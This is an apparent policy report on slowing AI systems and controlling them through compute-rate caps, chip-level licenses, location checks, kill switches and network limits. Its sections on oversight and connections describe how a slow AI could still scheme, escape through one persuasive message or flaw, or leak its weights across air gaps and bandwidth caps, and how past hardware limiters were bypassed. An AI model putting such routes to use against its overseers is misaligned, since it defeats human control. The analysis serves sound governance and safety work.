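To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's active weights from memory and do about two operations with each. The active weights are the ones used for that token, which in many large models are only some of the total. The H200 chip can fetch 4.8 trillion bytes per second and do 989 trillion operations per second. For a model with 4 billion weights of two bytes each, fetching takes 8 ÷ 4,800 seconds, or 1.7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.008 milliseconds. The arithmetic circuits spend over 99% of the time waiting, so they can run far slower before the model's output slows noticeably.

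*Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) notes that most types of hardware have separate core and memory clocks, and that lowering the core clock often saves power without slowing work limited by memory speed. Ma and colleagues tested this on five models of about 4 billion weights by lowering the core clock 61%, from 1,980 to 780 megahertz, and leaving the memory at full speed. In runs of about a thousand tokens, generation slowed by about 1% or less, except in one model that slowed by 4% when it served 32 streams at once. Most of the models used around a quarter less energy per token, so the same electricity could produce a third more text.

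Their setup makes the effect look larger than it would be on a well-tuned server. At the default clock, the software left the chip idle between steps for more than half of the time, and the slower arithmetic at lower clocks filled those gaps. The effect also shrinks with heavier loads. When the two models with the most common design wrote 16,000 tokens in each of 16 or more streams, the clock had to stay at 1,590 megahertz to keep the loss within 5%. A lower clock also doesn't always save energy. Wang and colleagues tried six clock settings on an H100, from 345 to 1,980 megahertz, and energy per token was lowest at 1,200 megahertz.

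When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so it uses each weight it fetches many times and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues model the time to read a prompt as inversely proportional to clock speed. Capping clock speed would therefore slow an AI's reading roughly in proportion, but would slow its writing and step-by-step reasoning much less.

A power cap is an even worse way to set a speed. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that a single reasoning request ran at about 48 tokens per second under every cap from 600 down to 400 watts. At 300 watts, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1. The chips drew about 420 watts without a cap, so the higher caps didn't slow them, while the 300-watt cap forced the clock down sharply. Other setups respond more smoothly. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language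 Model Inference* (2026) cites tests in which power caps cut the energy use of LLaMA-65B, an older Meta model, by 22–24% with a 5–8% loss of performance. A regulator could hardly predict a model's speed from a power cap without testing that model on that server.

It would make more sense to limit tokens per second directly, or memory speed. If a model has to fetch all its active weights for each token, one stream can't exceed

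tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights.

A 200-gigabyte model that uses all its weights and runs on two H200s could write at most 48 tokens per second. But this limit isn't fixed either. Spreading the model over 16 chips raises it to 384, though the time the chips spend exchanging results reduces the gain. In speculative decoding, a small helper model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. Inception Labs' Mercury 2 refines several blocks of text at the same time instead of writing from left to right. A cap on memory speed would need to cover every chip that works on the model, and even then it wouldn't determine the model's output speed.

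An owner can lock the clock speed of an Nvidia chip with one software command, and can presumably unlock it just as easily. A legal cap on clock speed would need a mechanism that is harder to reverse.

### Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s

Anthony Aguirre proposes the best-specified speed limit. In Keep the Future Human, he would cap the rate of computation at 10^20 FLOP/s, about what 100,000 H100s can do, and have companies report any model that runs above 10^18 FLOP/s. He would also set a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on total compute.

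Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define what the cap would measure. The output compute of an answer is all the computation that could have affected it, including the training of the model. The inference compute rate is how fast this total grows from one output to the next:

rate = (output compute of the new output − output compute of the last one) ÷ time between them.

Training computation appears in both terms and cancels out, leaving the computation used to produce the new output. For a single model running at a steady pace, Aguirre gives a simpler approximation, the total speed of the computers that run it.

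For a model with 100 billion active weights, each token takes about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s then allows 500 million tokens per second, enough for 50 million streams at 10 tokens per second or half a million at 1,000. The true number would be somewhat lower, because chips rarely reach their full speed when they generate text. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, that Chinese model has 49 billion active weights and writes 78.1 tokens per second. One stream therefore needs about 7.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap would allow 13 million such streams.

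The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is much more permissive than Aguirre's essay suggests. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text at human speed, so the cap would allow only 10,000 to 100,000 human-speed copies. He multiplies 560 trillion FLOP per token, his figure for the original GPT-4, by the seven tokens per second he thinks a model needs to keep up with human thought. The figure of 560 trillion looks like a unit error. At two operations per weight, it would imply 280 trillion active weights, but the same essay says that the largest models have up to trillions. With 560 billion FLOP per token, human speed takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap allows about 25 million copies.

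Aguirre makes a second estimate for models that reason at length before they answer. He thinks OpenAI's o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that competent people solve in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching their pace would take about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is equal to the cap. If that is right, the cap would limit the most compute-intensive kind of reasoning to about human speed. But at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, his estimate implies 5 to 50 billion tokens per puzzle, which is hard to believe.

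The effect of the cap also depends on what counts as one system. Under the full definition, two customers' unrelated conversations would have separate rates because they don't affect each other, so a company could run any number of them. Copies that pass work to each other would count together. This distinction is sensible because a coordinated group is more dangerous than the same number of separate chatbots. The simpler approximation would count everything on the cluster. By that measure, the largest known data center, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could exceed the cap 15-fold.

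The definition has a loophole. The count of earlier computation stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input, so a company could reset the count by having an employee edit what passes between two groups of copies. A regulator would have to decide how much editing is significant.

A system running at the speed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would reach the total compute cap of 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, if each step built on the ones before it with no significant human input in between. The cap on total compute would therefore constrain a very large project that ran on its own for a long time, but would hardly affect a chatbot.

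Like a cap on totals, the rate cap loosens as software improves, and Aguirre acknowledges that the limits may have to come down.

### How fast AI systems run today

Human reading speed is a natural benchmark for an AI system's speed. Most adults read around 240 words per minute, or roughly five tokens per second, which is close to Aguirre's rough figure of seven tokens per second for thought.

The leading models write about ten times as fast. *Claude Fable 5.1*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists that Anthropic model at 62.2 tokens per second, and between 55 and 69 depending on how hard it was set to think. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a slightly lower figure for Claude Opus 5. Smaller models and models on specialized hardware run much faster, according to MEO Advisors' June 2026 ranking, *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), and the comparison *Fastest AI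 in 2026*. The fastest large model in that comparison, Kimi K2.6, ran on chips from Cerebras, which builds very large processors with fast on-chip memory.

| Model | Tokens per second in one stream | Multiple of Aguirre's human pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (highest setting) | 45 | 6 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 8 | *Claude Debuts Another Opus* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | 9 | Artificial Analysis |
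| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 11 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 51 | MEO Advisors |
| Mercury 2 | 789–886 | 113–127 | *Fastest AI in 2026* |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 140 | *Fastest AI in 2026* |

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines millions of copies at work and compares them to a country of 50 million geniuses. In raw token speed, the leading models are at or just below the bottom of his range, and the fastest services are above the top. Aguirre's cap wouldn't rule this scenario out, since it would allow about 7 million copies of a model with 100 billion active weights to run at ten times human speed.

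The gap is wider for reading. Each H100 used to run such a model can process up to 5,000 prompt tokens per second, about a thousand times as fast as a person reads.

Tokens per second is an imperfect measure of thinking speed, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens on a point that a person sees at a glance. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 19.2 minutes per task on its highest setting, which is about 52,000 tokens at 45 tokens per second. Its *Comparison of Models* lists GPT-6 Luna at 0.6 minutes per task on a low setting.

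Developers can also make a system finish tasks sooner without making it generate tokens faster. OpenAI reports that in simulated tests of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. If that improvement came from using fewer steps, a cap on tokens per second wouldn't have prevented it.

### The case for slowness

Someone who supervises an AI has to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. Say this takes ten minutes. The table shows how much text a system could write in that time and how long one person would need to read it.

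| Speed of each copy | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token per second | 600 tokens, 2 minutes to read | 600,000 tokens, 33 hours |
| 7 tokens per second | 4,200 tokens, 14 minutes | 4.2 million tokens, 6 working weeks |
| 62 tokens per second | 37,000 tokens, 2 hours | 37 million tokens, 1 working year |
| 981 tokens per second | 590,000 tokens, 33 hours | 590 million tokens, 16 working years |

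At one token per second, one person could read everything as it appeared and stop the system mid-sentence. At the speed of today's leading models, one copy writes too fast for one person to read, and a thousand copies would need about 12,000 people reading at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* advertises a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, the company's term for helper copies directed by a lead copy, so the thousand copies in the right-hand column are realistic.

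Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* illustrates the point with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. The newsletter Import AI says that well-intentioned staff would probably find ways around an executive who is so slow and so seldom available, until most decisions no longer pass through the executive. The analogy assumes a speed gap about five times larger than the one between today's leading models and human thought, but even with a ninefold gap, the company would do 72 hours of work during those eight hours.

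Slowing an AI down helps most when it can do harm entirely inside computers. An attack on a company's network might consist almost wholly of thinking and typing, so running the AI at a tenth of the speed would give defenders up to ten times as long to respond. The gain is much smaller if the plan depends on the physical world. If an AI needs one hour to design a laboratory experiment that takes 30 days to run, slowing its thinking tenfold delays the result by nine hours, or just over 1%. Amodei makes the related point that the physical world, or the software an AI works with, may limit its speed anyway.

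### Objections to relying on slowness

A slow system can still make better plans than the people who watch it. A chess grandmaster will still beat a beginner if both take a day over each move. A superintelligence that wanted to escape might need only one persuasive message or one flaw that nobody else had noticed, and it could spend months writing the message or looking for the flaw while it behaved well. People would have more time to inspect what it was doing, but the extra time wouldn't help if they couldn't understand what they saw.

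This is a strong objection to relying on speed limits alone against a superintelligence. It is weaker for systems closer to human ability, because people can often recognize their mistakes and bad behavior given enough time. Running slowly also makes it harder for an AI to adapt after people discover its plan and start to respond.

Operators can offset a cap on the speed of each stream by running more copies. A thousand copies at one token per second write about as much as one copy at a thousand, so the cap does little to help a reviewer keep up unless the number of copies is also capped. A chip that serves many streams together fetches each weight once and uses it for all of them. Wang and colleagues found that going from 1 to 256 requests at a time cut the energy per token by a factor of 17 to 72. Running many slow copies together therefore costs much less per token than running one at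 a time, and a cap on each stream would push operators further towards running many copies.

Running more copies of an AI system can't fully make up for slowing it down, however. After ten minutes at one token per second, each copy has written only 600 tokens, so none of them has followed a long chain of reasoning. The copies could search widely for a weakness or write to thousands of people at the same time, but a problem with many steps that each depend on the one before would still take them a long time.

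AI monitors could do some of the reading that people can't. They can run much faster than the system they watch, and limiting that system's speed increases their advantage. The people in charge then have to trust the monitors, but have fewer alarms to check per hour than they would with a fast system.

The last big objection is commercial, because customers pay a good deal for speed. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as quick. The programmer Simon Willison reported that in February 2026 the fast mode of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost $225 per million output tokens for long prompts, six times the normal rate. A limit of seven tokens per second would stretch GPT-6 Astra's average task from 19 minutes to about two hours, and a limit of one token per second would stretch it to more than 14 hours. Few customers would accept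 such delays for interactive work, though some would for jobs that can run overnight.

Mild clock limits barely slow a model and can save money by reducing energy use. But a limit that reduces generation speed by 1% gives overseers only about 1% more time to watch what the model writes. Operators would have to slow today's leading models roughly ninefold to bring them down to human pace, and a company that did so alone would lose customers to faster rivals. A strict limit would probably have to apply to all competitors, or only to uses where a fast mistake would do more harm than the delay.

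## Building the limits into AI chips

A limit that applies to every competitor needs an enforcer. Inspectors can visit data centers and read company records, but if an owner can change a chip's settings with one software command, the owner may remove a cap as soon as the inspectors leave. The alternative is a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into a chip that enforces a rule about the chip's use or reports whether the rule is being followed. Such a feature could apply any of the caps described so far, and it stays with the chip if the chip is resold or stolen.

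The main proposals date from 2024. In January, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described two designs: a license that expires, and a fixed set of chips that can exchange data at full speed only with each other. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), described similar ideas in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and added a start switch that several parties control together. In December, CNAS (2024), a Washington security think tank, proposed an incentive. The US Commerce Department would define a set of security features, and exported chips that had them would be exempt from new restrictions. RAND and CNAS mainly wanted to keep American chips from the wrong users abroad, but the same features could enforce a worldwide cap on AI, and Aguirre relies on them for his caps in *Keep the Future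 Human*.

### A metered license, step by step

A metered license works much like a prepaid electricity meter.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, a long random number that never leaves the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages and so prove which chip it is. The manufacturer also stores the licensing authority's public key on the chip, which can check the authority's signatures but can't produce them.
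2. The authority writes a license, a short message that names the chip, an allowance and a serial number, and signs it.
3. The chip checks the signature, the name and the serial number, so that nobody can use a license twice or move it to another chip. It then adds the allowance to a counter.
4. While the chip works, a separate circuit subtracts from the counter. It could count operations, hours or tokens.
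5. At zero, the chip stops or drops to a low speed until it receives another valid license.

Suppose each license allows 6 × 10^20 FLOP. An H100 running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses that up in about a week, and the authority can then shut the chip down by not renewing the license. This has an advantage over a remote off switch, which an owner can block by unplugging a cable, because a metered chip stops once it has used its allowance even if it is disconnected. In RAND's version, the chip doesn't need a network because staff can bring the license in by hand.

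It is hard to choose how long each license should last. With weekly licenses, a dangerous system could run for up to a week after the authority decided to stop it. Hourly licenses would cut that to an hour, but an hour-long outage at the authority would then stop every hospital and bank that depended on the chips. One ordinary server could handle hourly renewals. At a kilobyte each, licenses for the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count would come to about 20 gigabytes an hour.

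A meter can also cap speed. An allowance of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP per hour holds an H100 to an average of 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of its normal rate. But the chip could use the whole allowance in six minutes and then sit idle for the rest of the hour. To keep the system slow all the time, a regulator has to release the allowance in much smaller portions, perhaps one every second.

The authority doesn't have to be a single body. Aguirre suggests that a license could need signatures from N of M governors. If five governments hold keys and three have to sign, then

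governments needed to stop the chips = M − N + 1 = 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

If all five have to sign, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. Sastry and colleagues compare this kind of shared control to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that several authorized people have to open together.

### Location, connections and reports

A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so

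greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 13 milliseconds to answer.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because signals in glass fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and busy networks add delays. Every unexplained 0.2 milliseconds adds 30 km to the estimated distance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that published *Should We Track AI Chips?* in 2026, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore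 from Shenzhen, but not one warehouse from the next. A chip that doesn't answer might be in China, broken, or in storage. The check also locates the secret key rather than the chip itself, so it only works if nobody can get the key out of the chip.

Knowing a chip's location doesn't limit what it does, so Aguirre proposes an allow-list of the other chips each chip may connect to. Two chips would prove their identities with their keys before exchanging any data, and each would reject any chip that wasn't on its list. This would cap the size of a cluster, and therefore how much training it could do in a reasonable time. A closed group of 256 H100s would take 124 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, but only 45 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, so enforcing the treaty would require much smaller groups.

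Customers still need to send in questions and get answers, so the chips can't be cut off completely. Sastry and colleagues suggest allowing full bandwidth between chips in the approved group and drastically capping all other traffic. This can work because training one model across several groups takes far more traffic than using a finished model.

If two groups of 256 chips train a model with 100 billion weights together, each group has to send the other its corrections to the weights after every batch of training data. At two bytes per weight, the corrections come to 200 gigabytes. If each chip has its own network link of 50 gigabytes per second, sending them takes 16 milliseconds. If each group as a whole is capped at one gigabit per second, it takes 27 minutes, and the transfers for a run of 100,000 batches would take five years. The same cap allows about 30 million tokens of text per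 second, over 20 times what 256 H100s could generate.

The cap is less effective if groups of chips can train a model while communicating less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers reported that groups training small models could exchange corrections 500 times less often with little loss in performance. At that rate, the transfers in the example would take under four days. A regulator would need a far lower cap or smaller groups, and Sastry and colleagues leave the right level to further research.

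A chip could record how much computation it did and sign the total. These signed reports wouldn't stop anything by themselves, but they would help a regulator catch lies. If a developer declared a training run of 10^24 FLOP and the signed totals from its chips added up to 5 × 10^24, an inspector would know to ask about the other 4 × 10^24. Aguirre would also have the chips prove which code and data went into a model, as well as how much compute. The reports could consist of totals and proofs, so the regulator wouldn't have to see the model.

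### What exists and what needs new designs

| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Metered license | Intel server chips with features that customers pay to unlock; phones that lock remotely | A counter on an AI chip that its owner can't reset or bypass |
| Location check | Prototypes on H100s; Nvidia tracking software | A check that holds up against a hostile owner |
| Allow-list | Lists of approved devices in ordinary network software | A list that the AI chip itself enforces |
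| Bandwidth cap | Export chips with one fixed, lower limit | Full speed to approved partners and a low cap for all others |
| Signed reports | H100s that sign a description of their own firmware and settings | Signed totals of training and inference |

Experts disagree about how ready this technology is. Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate both hardware-enabled mechanisms and hardware-based location tracking as low in readiness, which on their scale means that no functional prototype exists. That rating seems too low for location tracking, given the H100 prototypes, but those are software and nobody has shown that they withstand a determined owner. Aguirre is right that the parts exist, such as keys, signatures and secure startup, but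 combining them into something an owner can't defeat remains an unsolved problem. Sastry and colleagues call their own enforcement proposals "highly speculative".

Barnett and colleagues give their top rating to more conventional measures: tracking shipments through manufacturers, inspecting data centers, and installing building-level controls. These can start now, while a new chip feature has to wait for a new chip. The millions of chips already in use can gain only what a firmware update can add.

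### The mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold a graphics card with a built-in speed limit that owners badly wanted to remove. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, which was designed to recognize the calculations used to mine Ethereum and cut mining speed by about half. The company said that no one would be able to remove the limiter because the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software that operates the card) authenticated each other.

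A month later, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of the driver without the limiter. Nvidia tried again in May with new versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti. By August, miners had software that recovered about 70% of the full speed. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the limiter was introduced, the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most of the affected cards.

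This is a problem for some throttles but not all. The limiter had to slow mining without slowing games, so it relied on guesswork about what the owner was doing, based on the pattern of calculations. A meter that counts every operation needs no such guesswork. A rule that allowed inference but banned training would have much the same problem as the limiter, because the chip would have to tell the two apart while its owner tried to disguise training as inference.

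The circumstances were also unusually favorable to the miners. Nvidia sold the cards to anonymous customers all over the world, nobody inspected them afterwards, and every card earned more money with the limiter off. Governments can inspect large data centers and fine their owners, but a government trying to break a limit on AI chips could spend far more than a mining company could. The accidental release matters whoever the opponent is, because a signature can't protect a chip when the company holding the signing key signs the wrong software.

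### The H800 and the wrong bottleneck

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with chip-to-chip bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with export versions that stayed under the limit. The A800 was an A100 with its bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 cut from 900 to 400. Both performed the arithmetic used in AI as fast as the original chips.

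The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which came close to the best models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. The run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. DeepSeek's technical report says its engineers handled the slower links by setting aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip for communication and scheduling most transfers to happen while the other blocks were calculating. This used at most 15% of each chip's blocks, far too little to prevent the training run.

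Unlike the mining limiter, the H800's throttle seems to have held, since there is no public sign that anyone restored the missing bandwidth. But it was far too loose, because the chips could still exchange data thousands of times faster than under the one-gigabit cap in the earlier example, and Nvidia hadn't slowed the separate network that connects servers.

In October 2023 the US government dropped the bandwidth test, set new limits on computing power and banned both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but reads from memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. Text generation depends mostly on memory speed, so an H20 can generate text up to a fifth faster than an H100. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, called for an end to H20 shipments and stronger controls on chips for inference. Nvidia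 had twice designed a legal chip that performed well on properties the rules didn't measure, and regulators who limit only one property of a chip should expect this to happen again.

### What an owner can attempt

Someone who has a chip in their own building has the time and privacy to try to defeat its limits. They control its power, its cooling and every cable that leads to it. They can run any software on the server around it, delay or block its messages, and ruin a hundred chips to learn how one works. If every chip has the same flaw, one discovery can unlock millions of them, unless the design also makes the owner extract a different key from each chip.

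Security engineers want unique keys in every chip and a startup process that loads only signed firmware and can't go back to an older version with known flaws. They also want a sealed casing that shows when somebody has opened it or erases the keys when that happens, and independent teams to try to break the design before it ships. Sastry and colleagues expect hardware to resist tampering better than software because finished chips are hard to modify. But they warn that any addition to a chip can introduce new weaknesses, and that the mechanisms will also need outside checks and ordinary law enforcement.

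Inspections make the engineers' task easier. One unlocked H100 is nearly useless for training, as it would need 32 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A company that wanted to break the cap would have to alter chips by the hundred, and random inspections are good at finding that. If a fraction p of the chips at a site have altered meters and an inspector examines n of them,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

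If 1% of the chips have been altered and an inspector examines 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 95%, assuming the inspector can recognize it. The limiting mechanism therefore doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it leaves traces.

Licenses also help against smuggling, because a smuggled chip stops working when its allowance runs out. They don't stop chips that someone has both smuggled and altered to run without a license, and inspectors won't look where those chips are kept. For now, licenses also can't limit the million or so chips that inspectors might never find, because those chips have no meters.

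### The dispute over tracking

American politicians have taken up the mildest of these ideas, finding out where the chips are. The Chip Security Act was a response to reports of smuggling into China. Eight lawmakers introduced it in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, had earlier considered a plan that might also have kept chips from starting up in restricted countries, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*.

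The Chip Security Act was close to passing in December 2026. On 8 December, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that House leaders had put chip-tracking requirements into the annual defense bill and that a vote could come within days. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirmed that the text borrows from the Act.

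The Chip Security Act would require tracking but no other limits on chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches, excludes consumer hardware and leaves throttling to a later study. The act might not even add anything to a chip, because the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require such a mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first. The objection is fair, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

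Manufacturers and lawmakers have argued mostly about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Both the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund and Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) point to working prototypes on H100s. Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks its own AI chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

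On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is about half a percent of the world's AI chips, and Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. Tracking customers who cooperate is clearly feasible, but it remains to be seen whether the software works on smugglers, who have a strong incentive not to install it.

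Opponents also worry about false alarms. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that honest companies would bear the burden of unproven systems while smugglers kept using middlemen. Suppose a million exported chips have trackers, smugglers divert 1% of them, and the system flags every diverted chip but also 2% of the rest. Inspectors would then get 10,000 true alarms and 19,800 false ones. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency that enforces export controls as extremely short of resources, so it could struggle to follow up even the true alarms. Still, 10,000 real leads would be far more than it has now.

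Tracking also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent time on chips that are where they should be, for example in Malaysia. The defense bill addresses this separately by requiring a license for remote access.

### Kill switches and the power of the keys

Remote shutdown is much more contentious than tracking. In July 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Days later David Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote on its blog that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have any. He argued that hackers would eventually find any weakness built in on purpose. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip designed to let the US government listen in, which failed after researchers found flaws in it.

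Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this, since few Chinese customers would buy a chip that the US government could turn off. But the security argument is sound, and supporters of these mechanisms accept much of it. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI, could use a disabling feature to attack the computers that society depends on. Licenses that expire reduce this danger somewhat, because there is no "off" command to steal. An attacker would have to stop the authority from issuing renewals until the existing licenses expired.

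Reber also rejected the comparison with phones, which Aguirre uses to show that the technology is mature. A phone's owner wants the lock to work because it protects them from thieves, whereas a metered license enforces a regulator's limits on the owner. Game consoles are a closer match, and their manufacturers have spent decades trying to stop owners from running unapproved software, with mixed results.

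Even if the mechanism worked perfectly, whoever could withhold licenses could shut down a competitor, a critical newspaper's computers or another country's AI industry. AI chips are useful for almost anything, unlike uranium, to which supporters often compare them. Uranium has only two large-scale uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can police it without asking what anyone does with the electricity. To separate dangerous uses of chips from harmless ones, an authority may have to look at what people compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that such controls could violate civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments.

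Aguirre concedes that his plan looks a lot like nationalizing computation, but considers it safer than a government taking over the most powerful AI systems. He would limit oversight to a few large companies and to usage data, with monitoring software that anyone can inspect. Sastry and colleagues also want to exempt small-scale computing. As chips improve, however, a fixed cap would apply to smaller clusters and eventually single GPUs, so that exemption would shrink.

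Splitting the keys among several governments makes it harder for any one of them to abuse the system. But requiring every government to sign gives each a veto over everyone else's computing, while requiring only a few to sign leaves the rest dependent on the goodwill of those few. Sastry and colleagues similarly point out that vetoes can block useful technology as easily as dangerous technology. The keys also have to stay secret. In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and stole two of its software-signing certificates, which criminals soon used to make malware look legitimate.

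A chip that can only count its computations and stop at a limit fixed at the factory gives its operator the least power, and is harder to abuse than one that accepts new rules by remote update. But software improvements let the same amount of compute do more, perhaps ten times more each year, so a fixed cap becomes looser in effect and the authority would need the power to tighten it. An authority that can tighten the cap on everyone's chips can also tighten it on its opponents' chips. No chip design can prevent this without also blocking the updates that keep the cap useful.

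## Limiting an AI system's connections

A feature built into a chip can control which other chips it exchanges data with. Operators can also use ordinary network equipment to limit what a whole AI system exchanges with the outside world. They do this to keep the weights from getting out and to keep the system from acting on other people's computers. A limit that protects the weights well may do almost nothing to prevent harmful actions.

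### From an air gap to a capped link

The strictest option is an air gap, which means the computer has no network link to the outside world. Staff carry data in and out on drives and can check each one. An air gap removes the risk of a misconfigured firewall, but it still depends on the staff. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control computers had no internet connection. Somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB drive.

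Data can also cross an air gap by radio, though very slowly. In 2014, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made an unconnected computer send data to a nearby phone at 13 to 60 bytes per second. At the top rate, a 1-terabyte model would take more than 500 years to leak, but a password would take less than a second.

An air gap rules out most ways of selling AI. Customers reach chatbots and coding agents over the internet, and an agent that can't search the web, download software or open a customer's files can't do much of what people pay for. A developer can still sell to customers who run the model on their own isolated network, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it set up GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, but this puts a copy of the weights at another site. An air gap hinders research and testing less, because staff can copy in most of the software and data beforehand.

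A one-way link, or data diode, is a little looser. It has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so data can't flow back. If it points inward, an AI can receive news, scientific papers and software updates, and nothing can leave through the link. But the AI can't request anything, even a web page, because requests are outgoing messages. People outside have to guess what it will need, and staff have to read its answers on a screen in the building. If the link points outward, the AI can publish answers or send records to a monitor, and outsiders can't send it instructions, but the link doesn't stop the AI's weights from being sent out.

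Operators can also allow traffic both ways and have people approve it item by item, as in the LessWrong commenter's packet switch design. Approving whole requests is more realistic than approving packets, but it still takes a lot of work. Suppose an agent makes a request every 10 seconds and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge one. Each agent needs three reviewers on duty, and a system of a thousand agents needs 3,000. With one reviewer per agent, the agents run at a third of their normal pace. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests in a row also tend to stop reading them closely.

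To avoid this, operators often limit the system to a list of pre-approved services, which reduces its usefulness much less. However, the limit is only as good as the security of those services, some of which have their own internet access.

The least restrictive option is a cap on outgoing bandwidth, which lets the AI contact anyone but only send data slowly. This can hinder theft of the model's weights while still letting customers receive text, because the text is tiny compared with the weights.

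### A bandwidth cap as a guard on the weights

The time it takes to send a file out of a system is the file's size in bits divided by the bandwidth cap in bits per second. Barnett estimates the largest open models at about 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Claude Fable 5.1 generates text at 62 tokens per second, so at four bytes per token, a single stream needs only about 2 kilobits per second.

| Cap on outgoing traffic | Time for 1 terabyte to leave | Text streams the cap allows at once |
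|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 500,000 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 500 |
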